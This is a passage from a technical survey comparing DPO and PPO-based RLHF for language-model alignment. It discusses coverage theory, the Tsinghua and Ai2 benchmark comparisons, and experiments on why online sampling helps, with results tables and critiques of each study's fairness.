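Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a more general result that supports the same conclusion. If the policy and the reward model can express the same set of reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, DPO and RLHF have the same solutions, no matter how few of the possible responses the data covers. RLHF's solutions are then no longer a proper subset of DPO's. Swamy and colleagues do not dispute the Tsinghua experiments, which they list among several comparisons in which online methods did better, but they look for a different explanation.

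The most direct reply came from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), which objected that the example lets DPO's implied reward be wrong by any amount, and that its labeller always prefers $y_1$, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The paper gives a stricter version in which DPO's rewards for the familiar responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ are only slightly too low, but this is still enough to move probability to the unfamiliar response $y_3$. If each reward is 0.01 too low and $\beta$ is 0.1, both probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.1}$, and the missing 9.5% must go to $y_3$.

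This version still needs a reference model that gives $y_3$ zero probability. Song and colleagues also concede that RLHF fails on the same example if the reward model can give $y_3$ an unlimited score. They defend RLHF on the grounds that real reward scores have limits, since developers routinely clip or normalize them. If every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such guarantee, because its implied reward is a log-ratio that can grow without limit. But the RLHF guarantee is loose: with $R=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, it allows a divergence of 100, enough for a policy to put almost all its probability on responses that the reference model would practically never write.

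The worry behind the theorem holds up better than the theorem itself. DPO can lower the probability of a chosen response even when the reference model gives every response some probability, as in the earlier example of policy B. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows how this happens in a toy policy that ignores word order, so a response's probability depends only on how often each token occurs. If the chosen response is "yes it is" and the rejected one is "no it is", DPO raises the weight of "yes", lowers that of "no" and leaves the shared words unchanged. The response "yes yes yes" then gains the most probability, and as training continues it takes probability from the chosen response as well. Real language models attend to word order, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict what they will do.

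*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods pursue different objectives when the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough. If the chosen response has a reward 1 point higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy shifts the odds toward it by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model favors the rejected response by more than that, which is quite possible for long texts, the optimal policy will favor it too. DPO can then lower its loss without ever making the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. The paper's conclusion seems too strong, because if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the policy that RLHF would choose. The result is more convincing as a warning about starting either method from a poor SFT model.

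None of this proves that DPO has a lower performance ceiling than PPO under the conditions in which people use it, so the case for PPO has to rest on the experiments.

### Three changes that rescued PPO

Xu and colleagues tested their changes to PPO on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The figures below show pass@5 on the introductory problems, which is the share of problems for which at least one of five generated programs passes the tests. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

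| Training | pass@5 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1% |
| + large batches | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% |

Advantage normalization subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides them by their standard deviation. Raw advantages of 6, −2, −2 and −2 become about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. They would become the same numbers if the reward were ten times larger, so the size of an update no longer depends on the reward's scale. Normalization takes a line or two of code, and it raised the pass rate by 20 points.

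A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of which way to change the policy. In a separate test on APPS, Xu and colleagues found that increasing the batch from 64 to 512 responses raised the pass rate by roughly 10%. They recommend at least 512, far more than the 64 prompts per batch in the Ai2 experiments.

The last change makes the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen. After each update, its weights become a weighted average of their old values and the policy's, so the KL penalty limits sudden changes but still allows the policy to move far from its starting point over a whole run. The experiments therefore depart from the theorem, which assumes a fixed reference model. In the example with three responses, a moving reference model could eventually give $y_3$ some probability.

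The table shows how a hard-to-use method can set back a newcomer. Someone who started from the SFT model and ran basic PPO would have cut its pass rate by more than half. Adding the most important fix would still have left the model half a point below SFT. PPO beats SFT only after the second change, and the full recipe ends 5.8 points above it. A researcher who could do only two or three runs could reasonably have concluded that RL harms code models and moved on.

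The order of the rows affects how much credit each change gets. Large batches might have helped more or less if Xu and colleagues had added them first. A poor setup also hurts more on some tasks than on others. On a dialogue dataset, where an existing reward model scored the responses, all four versions of PPO scored between 0.70 and 0.72. Someone who tested PPO only on dialogue could have left out advantage normalization without noticing any harm.

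This difficulty need not last, because a library can include all three changes by default. Xu and colleagues released their PPO code, which can train models with 70 billion parameters. Much of the difficulty of using PPO in 2023 came from a lack of knowledge that is easy to apply once published.

### Dialogue and safety

The dialogue test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. PPO earned the highest reward, ahead of DPO, RRHF, PRO, and iterative DPO. RRHF and PRO, like DPO, need no reward model. Iterative DPO uses one to rank new responses from the current policy before each round.

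Experiments on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, help explain why DPO struggled. Xu and colleagues first applied DPO to a general SFT model whose responses differed from those in the dataset. The final model was safer when they added a round of SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO. This fits their theory that DPO goes wrong when the reference model and the preference data are far apart. It also matches the DPO paper's advice to run SFT on the chosen responses when the original SFT model is unavailable.

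Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe gave a clearer safety signal, but it also discarded good data and made the model less helpful. Iterative DPO worked better, and after several rounds it matched PPO's safety rate.

Based on these tests, the paper recommends that DPO users run SFT on the chosen responses, label carefully, and keep generating fresh responses. Generating fresh responses removes much of DPO's convenience because a team must train a reward model and alternate between sampling and training, though it still avoids the value model and can sample in a few large batches. DPO can therefore close some of the gap with PPO by becoming more like it, but this makes it harder to run than the version that became popular.

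### Competitive programming

The widest gaps appeared on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming competition problems. For the 10@1k score, a model can write 1,000 programs for each problem and submit ten. Xu and colleagues trained versions of Meta's 34-billion-parameter code model, Code Llama.

| Training | CodeContests, 10@1k |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0% |
| SFT, then iterative DPO | 3.2% |
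| SFT, then PPO | 22.4% |

PPO also beat the previous best result, 16.4%, set by DeepMind's larger 41-billion-parameter model, AlphaCode. The test set has only 165 problems, so PPO solved about 12 more than SFT. That is a useful gain, but too few problems to be a strong basis for ranking methods.

The DPO result is weak evidence of DPO's ceiling. A method with a low ceiling would level off early, perhaps a few points above SFT, but this model's score fell from 15.2% to 0%, so training must have damaged it. Iterative DPO did almost as badly despite using fresh samples, which suggests that old data was not the only cause.

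Results elsewhere were closer. On APPS, PPO improved on SFT with the 34-billion-parameter model, but SFT alone scored slightly higher than PPO with the 7-billion-parameter model. The abstract's claim that PPO surpasses other methods "in all cases" is an overstatement, given this result and the tie on safety.

### How even the comparison was

Xu and colleagues gave PPO more attention than DPO. For DPO, they used the default $\beta$ and learning rate that Rafailov and colleagues had chosen for much smaller models and easier tasks, and searched only over batch sizes, though they tried other values of $\beta$ and other reference models in an appendix. In the code experiments, they trained DPO for one pass over its data and PPO for 16, keeping the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation problems. More passes would hardly have helped a DPO run that was already getting worse, but a lower learning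 rate or an earlier checkpoint might have.

The DPO paper had the opposite imbalance, since it tuned PPO carefully in only one of its three tasks. Each team understood its own favored method best. Xu and colleagues had more reason for uneven effort, because they wanted to find out what PPO could do when run well. Their results are better evidence of that than of how good DPO can get.

Xu and colleagues gave PPO a moving reference model but left plain DPO with a frozen one, and a moving one might have helped DPO too. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024), from the same month, applied a moving reference model to DPO, either by blending the policy's weights into the reference model after every step or by copying them over at fixed intervals. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised DPO's win rate on a general chat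 benchmark by 9.5 points.

In the code experiments, PPO also had the model write programs throughout training and used their test results immediately, whereas plain DPO trained on stored programs. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, show how much this difference can matter. They had three code models, each with about 7 billion parameters, write eight programs per problem, then paired one program that passed the tests with one that failed. About 3,000 such pairs were enough for DPO to improve all three models. CodeQwen1.5, for example, rose from 82.9% to 87.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

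Miao and colleagues then swapped the training data between two of the models. CodeQwen1.5 still improved when trained on programs that DeepSeek-Coder had written, though by less. DeepSeek-Coder, trained on CodeQwen1.5's programs, scored below its starting point on three of four benchmarks. So DPO can work on code, but whether it does depends partly on which model wrote the training programs. However, HumanEval is far easier than CodeContests, and they did not run PPO, although they argue that its rewards are too coarse for code. Their study suggests that the 0% result was a failure of one setup, but it doesn't show whether DPO with better data would have reached 22.4%.

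Apart from tuning, programming may also favor RL because tests supply a nearly exact reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) uses reward accuracy to reconcile the two papers, arguing that RLHF won in the Tsinghua experiments because its reward signal was accurate and that DPO won in the original ones because the reward model was weak. The paper's theory supports the first explanation. With the true reward, exact RL finds the best policy the model can represent, while DPO can remain stuck at the reference model, in some cases even with fresh samples. The second explanation doesn't fit all the evidence, because in the DPO paper's sentiment task, DPO beat a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. That task was easy enough for a small model to do well with either method. On hard problems whose answers a program can check, the Tsinghua results gave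 researchers a good reason to accept PPO's difficulty, but for ordinary chat the advantage was smaller and depended on an imperfect reward model.

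## The Ai2 comparison of 2024, in which data mattered more than the algorithm

In the Tsinghua experiments, PPO's clearest wins were in programming, where tests supply the reward. Most open models were general assistants, and there was little public evidence on which method suited them better. When a reader of Interconnects asked Lambert for research showing that PPO was better than DPO, he replied that it was "mostly behind closed doors of big companies". In Interconnects' 2024 *RLHF roundup*, he reported off-the-record claims that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". The people making these claims did not say which benchmarks the figure referred to.

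Lambert and his colleagues at Ai2 wanted to make sure that staying with DPO wasn't holding them back. They spent some weeks building a PPO system, which he called "definitely not easy", and ran the comparison published as *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, while the choice of preference data made several times as much difference.

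### One starting model and eleven benchmarks

Nearly all the runs started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model after SFT. Ivison and colleagues first trained it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. They then picked five datasets and trained the model on each, once with DPO and once with PPO. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs that DPO used and took the prompts from the same dataset, so both methods had the same labelled data. To save compute, they cut the larger datasets in this second experiment to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback.

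The 11 benchmarks fall into six categories, and the overall score is the average of the six category scores. Truthfulness and factuality have one benchmark each, so each counts for a sixth of the total. The three instruction-following benchmarks count for an eighteenth each.

The tuning was more even than in either earlier comparison. The team tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and for PPO they tried four strengths of KL penalty, several batch sizes and longer training. But they ran each final configuration only once because of the cost.

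### The spread between datasets

These are the results for some of the DPO runs, which differ only in their preference data:

| Preference data | Source of the labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human votes | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | Human ratings by aspect | 9,270 | 58.0 |
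| HH-RLHF | Human choices | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | AI rankings | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | AI ratings | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspects | AI ratings by aspect | 60,908 | 61.0 |

The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart. This gap somewhat exaggerates the importance of data, because it compares the extremes of 14 options and much of it comes from low safety scores after training on Chatbot Arena votes. The 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, and the 2023 votes cut it to 67.3. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without those two datasets, the overall scores range from 56.2 to 61.0.

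Comparing the best dataset with a typical one is fairer. The median score is 57.2, and the best dataset scored 3.8 points higher. Switching from DPO to PPO on the best dataset added another 1.2 points.

More data was not reliably better. HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth as many pairs. The method of turning ratings into labels also affected the results. GPT-4 had rated each UltraFeedback response overall and on separate aspects such as helpfulness, and picking the better response by the average of the aspects instead of the overall rating raised the score from 60.3 to 61.0. This gain of 0.7 points equals PPO's average lead and requires no new responses or training method. The strength of the models that wrote the responses mattered less. With 10,000 prompts each, pairs written by the strongest, middle and weakest groups of models led to scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

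### Where PPO's lead comes from

The next table subtracts DPO's score from PPO's on each of the five matched datasets.

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
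| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO does better on all five datasets, and the paper reports the average difference as statistically significant. A paired t-test on the five averages gives a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to 1.3 points. So PPO probably has an advantage here, but the results don't show whether it is negligible or about as large as the gain on UltraFeedback.

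Coding is the only category in which PPO wins on every dataset. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe but PPO reduced safety less. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse on safety on average. Most of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar, where PPO also lost 8 points on truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to work through math problems step by step without being shown examples, which may explain part of the reasoning gain.

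The difference in instruction following was near zero because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. PPO was ahead by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, and also tended to do better on the older AlpacaEval. For the category to be nearly level, PPO must have lost about 3 points or more on IFEval, which uses a program to check instructions such as a minimum word count. This fits what Lambert wrote in Interconnects, that the PPO models scored well on AlpacaEval but were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

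The main PPO run on UltraFeedback scored 62.2, but another table in the appendix gives 61.7 for the same setup. This half-point difference, which is most of the average lead, suggests how much single runs can vary.

### From 56.8 to 62.8

The recipe that the paper recommends builds up in steps:

| Step | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.8 | |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 58.1 | +1.3 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +2.9 |
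| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| The same with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same with extra math and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

The larger reward model improved math scores but barely changed the others. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, was 46% after SFT, 53% after PPO with the small reward model and 58% with the large one.

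Unlike offline DPO, PPO needs no labelled responses for its training prompts, so a developer can add prompts from the area that needs work. When Ivison and colleagues used the questions from GSM8K's training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the test set reached 62%. With the small UltraFeedback reward model, math prompts gave worse results than ordinary ones, perhaps because that reward model had not learned to score answers to math questions. Mixing math and coding prompts into the general set didn't improve overall performance, even with the large reward model.

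### What the extra points cost

Ivison and colleagues report training times but did not measure compute directly. DPO on UltraFeedback took 9 hours. PPO took three days according to one appendix and 60 hours according to another, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. They ran PPO on a size-256 pod of Google's TPUv3 chips but don't say whether the pod they used for DPO was the same size or half that size.

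If the pods were the same size, PPO needed about eight or nine times as much compute as DPO, and the difference is even larger if DPO ran on the smaller pod. DPO gained 4.2 points over SFT, or one point for every 2 hours. PPO gained another 1.2 points but took 61 to 73 more hours, or one point for every 50 to 60 hours.

The team also tried to make PPO faster by sampling responses to more prompts at once. These are the results on UltraFeedback, with PPO times that exclude the reward model:

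| Method | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9 hours | 61.0 |
| PPO, 512 prompts at a time | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| PPO, 256 prompts at a time, four responses each | 32 hours | 61.4 |
| PPO, 64 prompts at a time | 60 hours | 61.7 |

In the faster runs, the policy has already changed by the time it trains on the later responses in a batch. The 12-hour version of PPO scored about the same as DPO, so in these results PPO has an advantage only in the slow version. But the differences are small and each version was run only once, so the ordering could be partly due to chance.

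A team could also spend the same compute on giving DPO more data. In the matched comparison on 60,908 StackExchange pairs, PPO scored 57.3 and DPO 56.7. DPO scored 57.8 when trained on 500,000 StackExchange pairs. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, that larger run would take about 74 hours, close to the time for one PPO run. On the full versions of Nectar and HH-RLHF, DPO scored 0.5 and 0.2 points higher, respectively, than PPO on the reduced sets, with an estimated 27 and 23 hours of training. These comparisons reflect the choice facing a team with a large dataset and limited compute, but they aren't a fair test of the algorithms because DPO gets more labels, and the differences are again small.

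The five matched datasets rank in the same order by DPO score as by PPO score: UltraFeedback, Nectar, HH-RLHF, StackExchange and Chatbot Arena. Because DPO takes less compute, this supports using it to choose the data and saving RL for the final run, which is roughly how the Ai2 study proceeded.

Some of the compute time was due to the software available then. Lambert (2024), in *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, noted that generation was very slow without specialized inference tools such as vLLM, and that a 70-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size could barely fit on a size-512 TPU system.

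### Good enough, or PPO below its potential

One way to read these results is that DPO was good enough. On the same data, DPO gained 4.2 points over SFT, while PPO gained 5.4 with a reward model the same size as the policy. DPO used roughly an eighth of the compute. Almost any team that had not yet found its best dataset would have gained more by looking for it than by building a PPO system.

The other reading is that Ai2's version of PPO was still well short of what the method can do. The main reason to suspect this is the reward model in the main comparison, which scored 61.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. Guessing would score about 50, and according to Interconnects, the best reward models had passed 90 by mid-2024. But PPO did slightly worse, averaging 61.6, when it used a reward model of the same size that was trained on a mixture of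 datasets and scored 79.8 on RewardBench.

Best-of-16 sampling gives a more direct sign of unused potential. Ivison and colleagues applied it to the SFT model, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers without further training.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best of 16 from SFT model | GSM8K, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | 67.0% | 58.0% |

The reward model could pick out much better math answers than the policy had learned to write with PPO. Best-of-16 also stays fairly close to the SFT model it samples from, since the KL divergence between the selected answers and that model is at most $\log 16-15/16$, or about 1.8. At the $\beta$ of 0.05 that the team used with the small reward model, the KL penalty for moving that far would be less than 0.1 points of reward, so it probably wasn't the obstacle.

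Part of the gap arose because best-of-16 applied the reward model directly to the math questions, while PPO trained mostly on other prompts. With GSM8K's training questions, PPO reached 62%, which closes nearly half of the gap to 67%. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO beat best-of-16 with both reward models. So PPO had room to improve in math, but not necessarily in every skill.

Ivison and colleagues also did not use everything then known about running PPO. Of the three changes recommended in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, they adopted advantage normalization but kept a frozen reference model and small updates. They collected no new preference labels during training, which they mention as one way to improve PPO that they could not explore.

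Running PPO for longer did not improve every benchmark. As the best run continued from one pass over the prompts to three, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, but GSM8K scores peaked after one pass and IFEval scores after half a pass. The policy was earning higher scores from a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences while getting worse at tasks with checkable answers. That kind of plateau reflects the reward model's limits and is weak evidence about PPO's ceiling.

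Evidence from other starting models is mixed. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that early attempts to use PPO with other base models had been less successful than with Llama 2. The final version of the paper includes runs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using the same settings. DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8. The accompanying text says that DPO did better, which contradicts the scores and is probably a slip. When the team added the math and coding prompts to the last setup, the average fell by almost 7 points to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3, because the reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change had lowered the older model's average by only 0.4 points.

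None of these runs came close to the private claims. If "5%" meant a relative improvement, it would be about 3 points on DPO's score of 61.0, but PPO's largest lead in the final comparisons was 1.8 points. Companies may well have gained more from PPO by using larger policies, better reward models and a steady supply of new labels. They may also have measured it on benchmarks that favor PPO, as AlpacaEval does here. We can't tell without published numbers, so the claims are a reason to test PPO under better conditions but not a substitute for doing so.

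The study supports the first reading much more strongly, at least for teams using public data and models of about this size. It is also evidence against the idea that everyone had simply stopped looking, since a group that had done much to popularize DPO built the harder system to check. In his later course, Lambert says that DPO has only "a slightly lower performance ceiling" than online methods and that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. The small but consistent gap Ai2 found fits that view, although the study could not establish whether PPO's advantage came from using a reward model or from training on fresh responses.

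## Tests of whether fresh samples explain the advantage of online training

PPO outperformed DPO in both the Tsinghua and the Ai2 experiments, but switching from DPO to PPO changes the loss, adds a reward model and introduces fresh responses all at once. If the fresh responses account for most of the advantage, a developer could keep the DPO loss, generate new responses during training and reach a higher ceiling without full RL.

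Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish how the data arrives, offline or online, from its source. Data is on-policy if the current model generated it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. A developer who samples pairs from the SFT model, labels them and then runs DPO is training offline, but the data is on-policy at the first update and goes out of date as the policy changes.

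### One loss with stored and fresh responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested the effect of fresh responses by using the same loss for online and offline training. They chose IPO, the relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between two responses. The offline runs took responses from an existing dataset, and the online runs sampled them from the current policy. The team did not use PPO because it depends on its own samples and has no obvious offline version.

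The four tasks used OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, both to relabel all four datasets and to judge the results. The policies had only 770 million parameters, as did a second preference model that labelled the online samples. This smaller preference model was trained on the same relabelled pairs that the offline runs used, so the online runs had no extra information about the larger model's preferences.

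Tang and colleagues compared runs at equal KL divergence from the SFT model instead of equal compute. Online and offline training both optimize an imperfect substitute for the judge's preferences, so the win rate rises as the policy moves away from the SFT model and later falls. Plotting win rate against KL divergence shows each method's peak win rate, which is closer to a performance ceiling than a score after a fixed number of steps. However, the comparison doesn't account for the extra compute that online training requires.

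Online training reached a higher peak on all four tasks, by a wider margin on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. It also generally had the higher win rate at equal divergence. Tuning can't easily explain this, because the team pooled offline runs with different learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths but used a single configuration online. (Earlier work had tuned that configuration extensively for summarization.)

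They then tested five possible explanations for the gap.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers a wider range of responses | Save everything an online run generates, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored responses are too weak | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than SFT |
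| Offline policies are poor judges of responses | Compare judging accuracy with win rate | Preference models judge better than policies do, but offline policies that judge better don't write better |
| Losses that contrast two responses work badly offline | Run SFT on the better response of each pair instead | The gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

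The shuffling test is the most informative. When the saved data is kept in its original order, offline training repeats the online run update by update. Shuffling changes only when the policy trains on each response, not the responses or their labels, yet on most tasks it removed nearly all of the benefit of online training. Performance dropped only when the shuffling was heavy, so responses apparently need to be recent but don't need to come from the latest version of the policy.

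The test with better responses supports the same conclusion. Pairs from a much stronger policy were of little use to a model that would not yet write anything like them. Offline training did best when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. This suggests building the dataset from the starting model's own responses as a cheap partial remedy. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for research agents (AI systems that search for information over many steps) to avoid the cost of online RL. Its SFT model attempts each task several times, and the two best and two worst attempts form four preference pairs, giving about 21,000 pairs in total.

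Some conclusions in the table are less firm than they appear. When Tang and colleagues used SFT on the better response, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage does seem to explain the gap for that loss. Larger policies also benefited more from the shuffled data on two of the three tasks where the team tested them. All the models were small or old by 2024 standards, and the team acknowledges that newer ones might behave differently.

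*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Google DeepMind, found that fresh samples help most when the responses that the reward model scores highest lie outside the preference data. If the dataset already contains them, online training has no clear advantage. The paper groups fresh sampling with losses that lower the probability of rejected responses, because both are "mode-seeking", meaning they concentrate probability on a few high-reward responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. The two worked best together, as in online DPO.

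### The coverage argument

Song and colleagues explain the gap through coverage, which describes how well the data represents the responses that a policy might write. Suppose the learned reward is accurate on average for responses drawn from the reference model. Training then changes which responses are common, and the reward may be much less accurate for the new ones. The possible damage depends on how far a policy can raise any response's probability:

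$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses, then for both DPO and RLHF the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For DPO, $C$ must cover every possible policy, which Song and colleagues call global coverage. For RLHF, $C$ must cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the RLHF penalty acts on the policy's own samples and keeps the policy within that distance.

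Global coverage is an extreme requirement because one possible policy always writes a response to which the reference model gives a probability of $10^{-30}$. $C$ must therefore be at least $10^{30}$, which makes the guarantee for DPO worthless. The guarantee for RLHF is better but can also fail, because the earlier KL limit still allows policies that favor such responses. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that $C$ is reasonably small for nearby policies. They also assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that both the true and the learned rewards are bounded.

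Their experiment tests whether fresh samples help even if nobody scores them, as they should if uncontrolled drift is what holds DPO back. The method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and samples responses from the current policy only to measure and penalize KL divergence. On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These are averages over three runs. HyPO's win rates were still lower than published results for PPO in a similar setup, so controlling drift recovers only part of the gap.

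The more recent *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also supports the argument. It treats coverage as improving during training, since each new batch comes from a better policy and so represents good responses better than the last. In its experiments, on-policy DPO beat off-policy versions and improved steadily, while existing methods sometimes got worse with more rounds. The paper also proves that DPO can converge in two rounds if the set of responses is carefully designed before training, so in theory good planning could replace much of the sampling.

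*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with online GRPO on a narrow audio task at four strengths of KL penalty. With a weak penalty, the DPO models often failed to produce output in the required format. GRPO penalized every malformed response the policy wrote, so the policy learned to avoid them. The DPO models' failure is the kind of drift the theory predicts, but the two methods also used different losses.

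### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage is the whole explanation. They trained models on Reddit summaries both offline and online, using the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of updates. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same preference data. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and applied DPO to the best and worst. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the dataset.

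The advantage of online training is puzzling because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgments. In principle, DPO should be able to learn everything useful from the original pairs.

They argue that judging a response is often easier than writing one, so a model needs fewer examples to learn to judge. In a maze, for example, a judge can recognize a good route by checking only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must know which way to turn at every point to produce one. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and RL then searches for a policy that does well under that rule. DPO has to find a good policy among all possible ones, including many that fit the labels but correspond to no simple rule.

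The argument assumes that the true reward is simpler than the best policy. It also assumes that training finds simple reward functions from fewer examples, even when the reward model is as large as the policy, and that RL can then find the best policy under the learned reward.

Swamy and colleagues first checked that judging summaries is easy. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking out the best of several summaries as one of the same size. They then predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and tried two:

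- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, producing a summary is not much harder than judging one. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most.
- **ROUGE-L as the reward.** This metric measures how closely a summary matches the wording of a particular human-written one. A judge would need to know that text, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement.

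Both predictions came true, but other theories can also explain the results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset covers them better, and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model labels summaries of new posts without access to the reference text, so its labels are probably poor. Almost any theory predicts little benefit from poor labels. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

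Their case against coverage also has a weakness. They point out that the offline and online runs had the same penalty for departing from the reference model. But in DPO that penalty acts only on the responses in the training data, so it restrains a policy more effectively when those are the policy's own responses.

In another of their experiments, all of the original pairs came from the SFT model. Sampling from that model again and labelling the new responses with the reward model did no better than offline DPO, but sampling from the model after DPO and training it for another round still helped. This agrees with the DeepMind finding that the benefit depends on sampling from the policy as it changes.

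### How much comes from the preference model

Online training usually uses a separate preference or reward model as well as fresh responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate the effects of the two. Their method, DP3O, trains a preference model on the stored pairs and gives its estimates to DPO as softer labels, without sampling any new responses. For example, if the preference model estimates a 60% chance that a labeller would choose the better response, DPO aims for a smaller margin than it would with a plain label.

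They compared it with offline DPO and with three rounds of iterative DPO, in which the preference model ranked the new responses. All runs used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and the researchers treated a larger reward model's judgments as correct. The scores are average win rates, and the middle columns show results with some of the labels reversed at random.

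| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With the original labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The paper describes its performance as comparable to iterative DPO, which overstates the result because DP3O still trailed by 4.7 points. Fresh responses probably account for the remaining gap. DeepMind's shuffling test supports this, because training on shuffled data used labels from the same preference model as online training but still did worse on most tasks.

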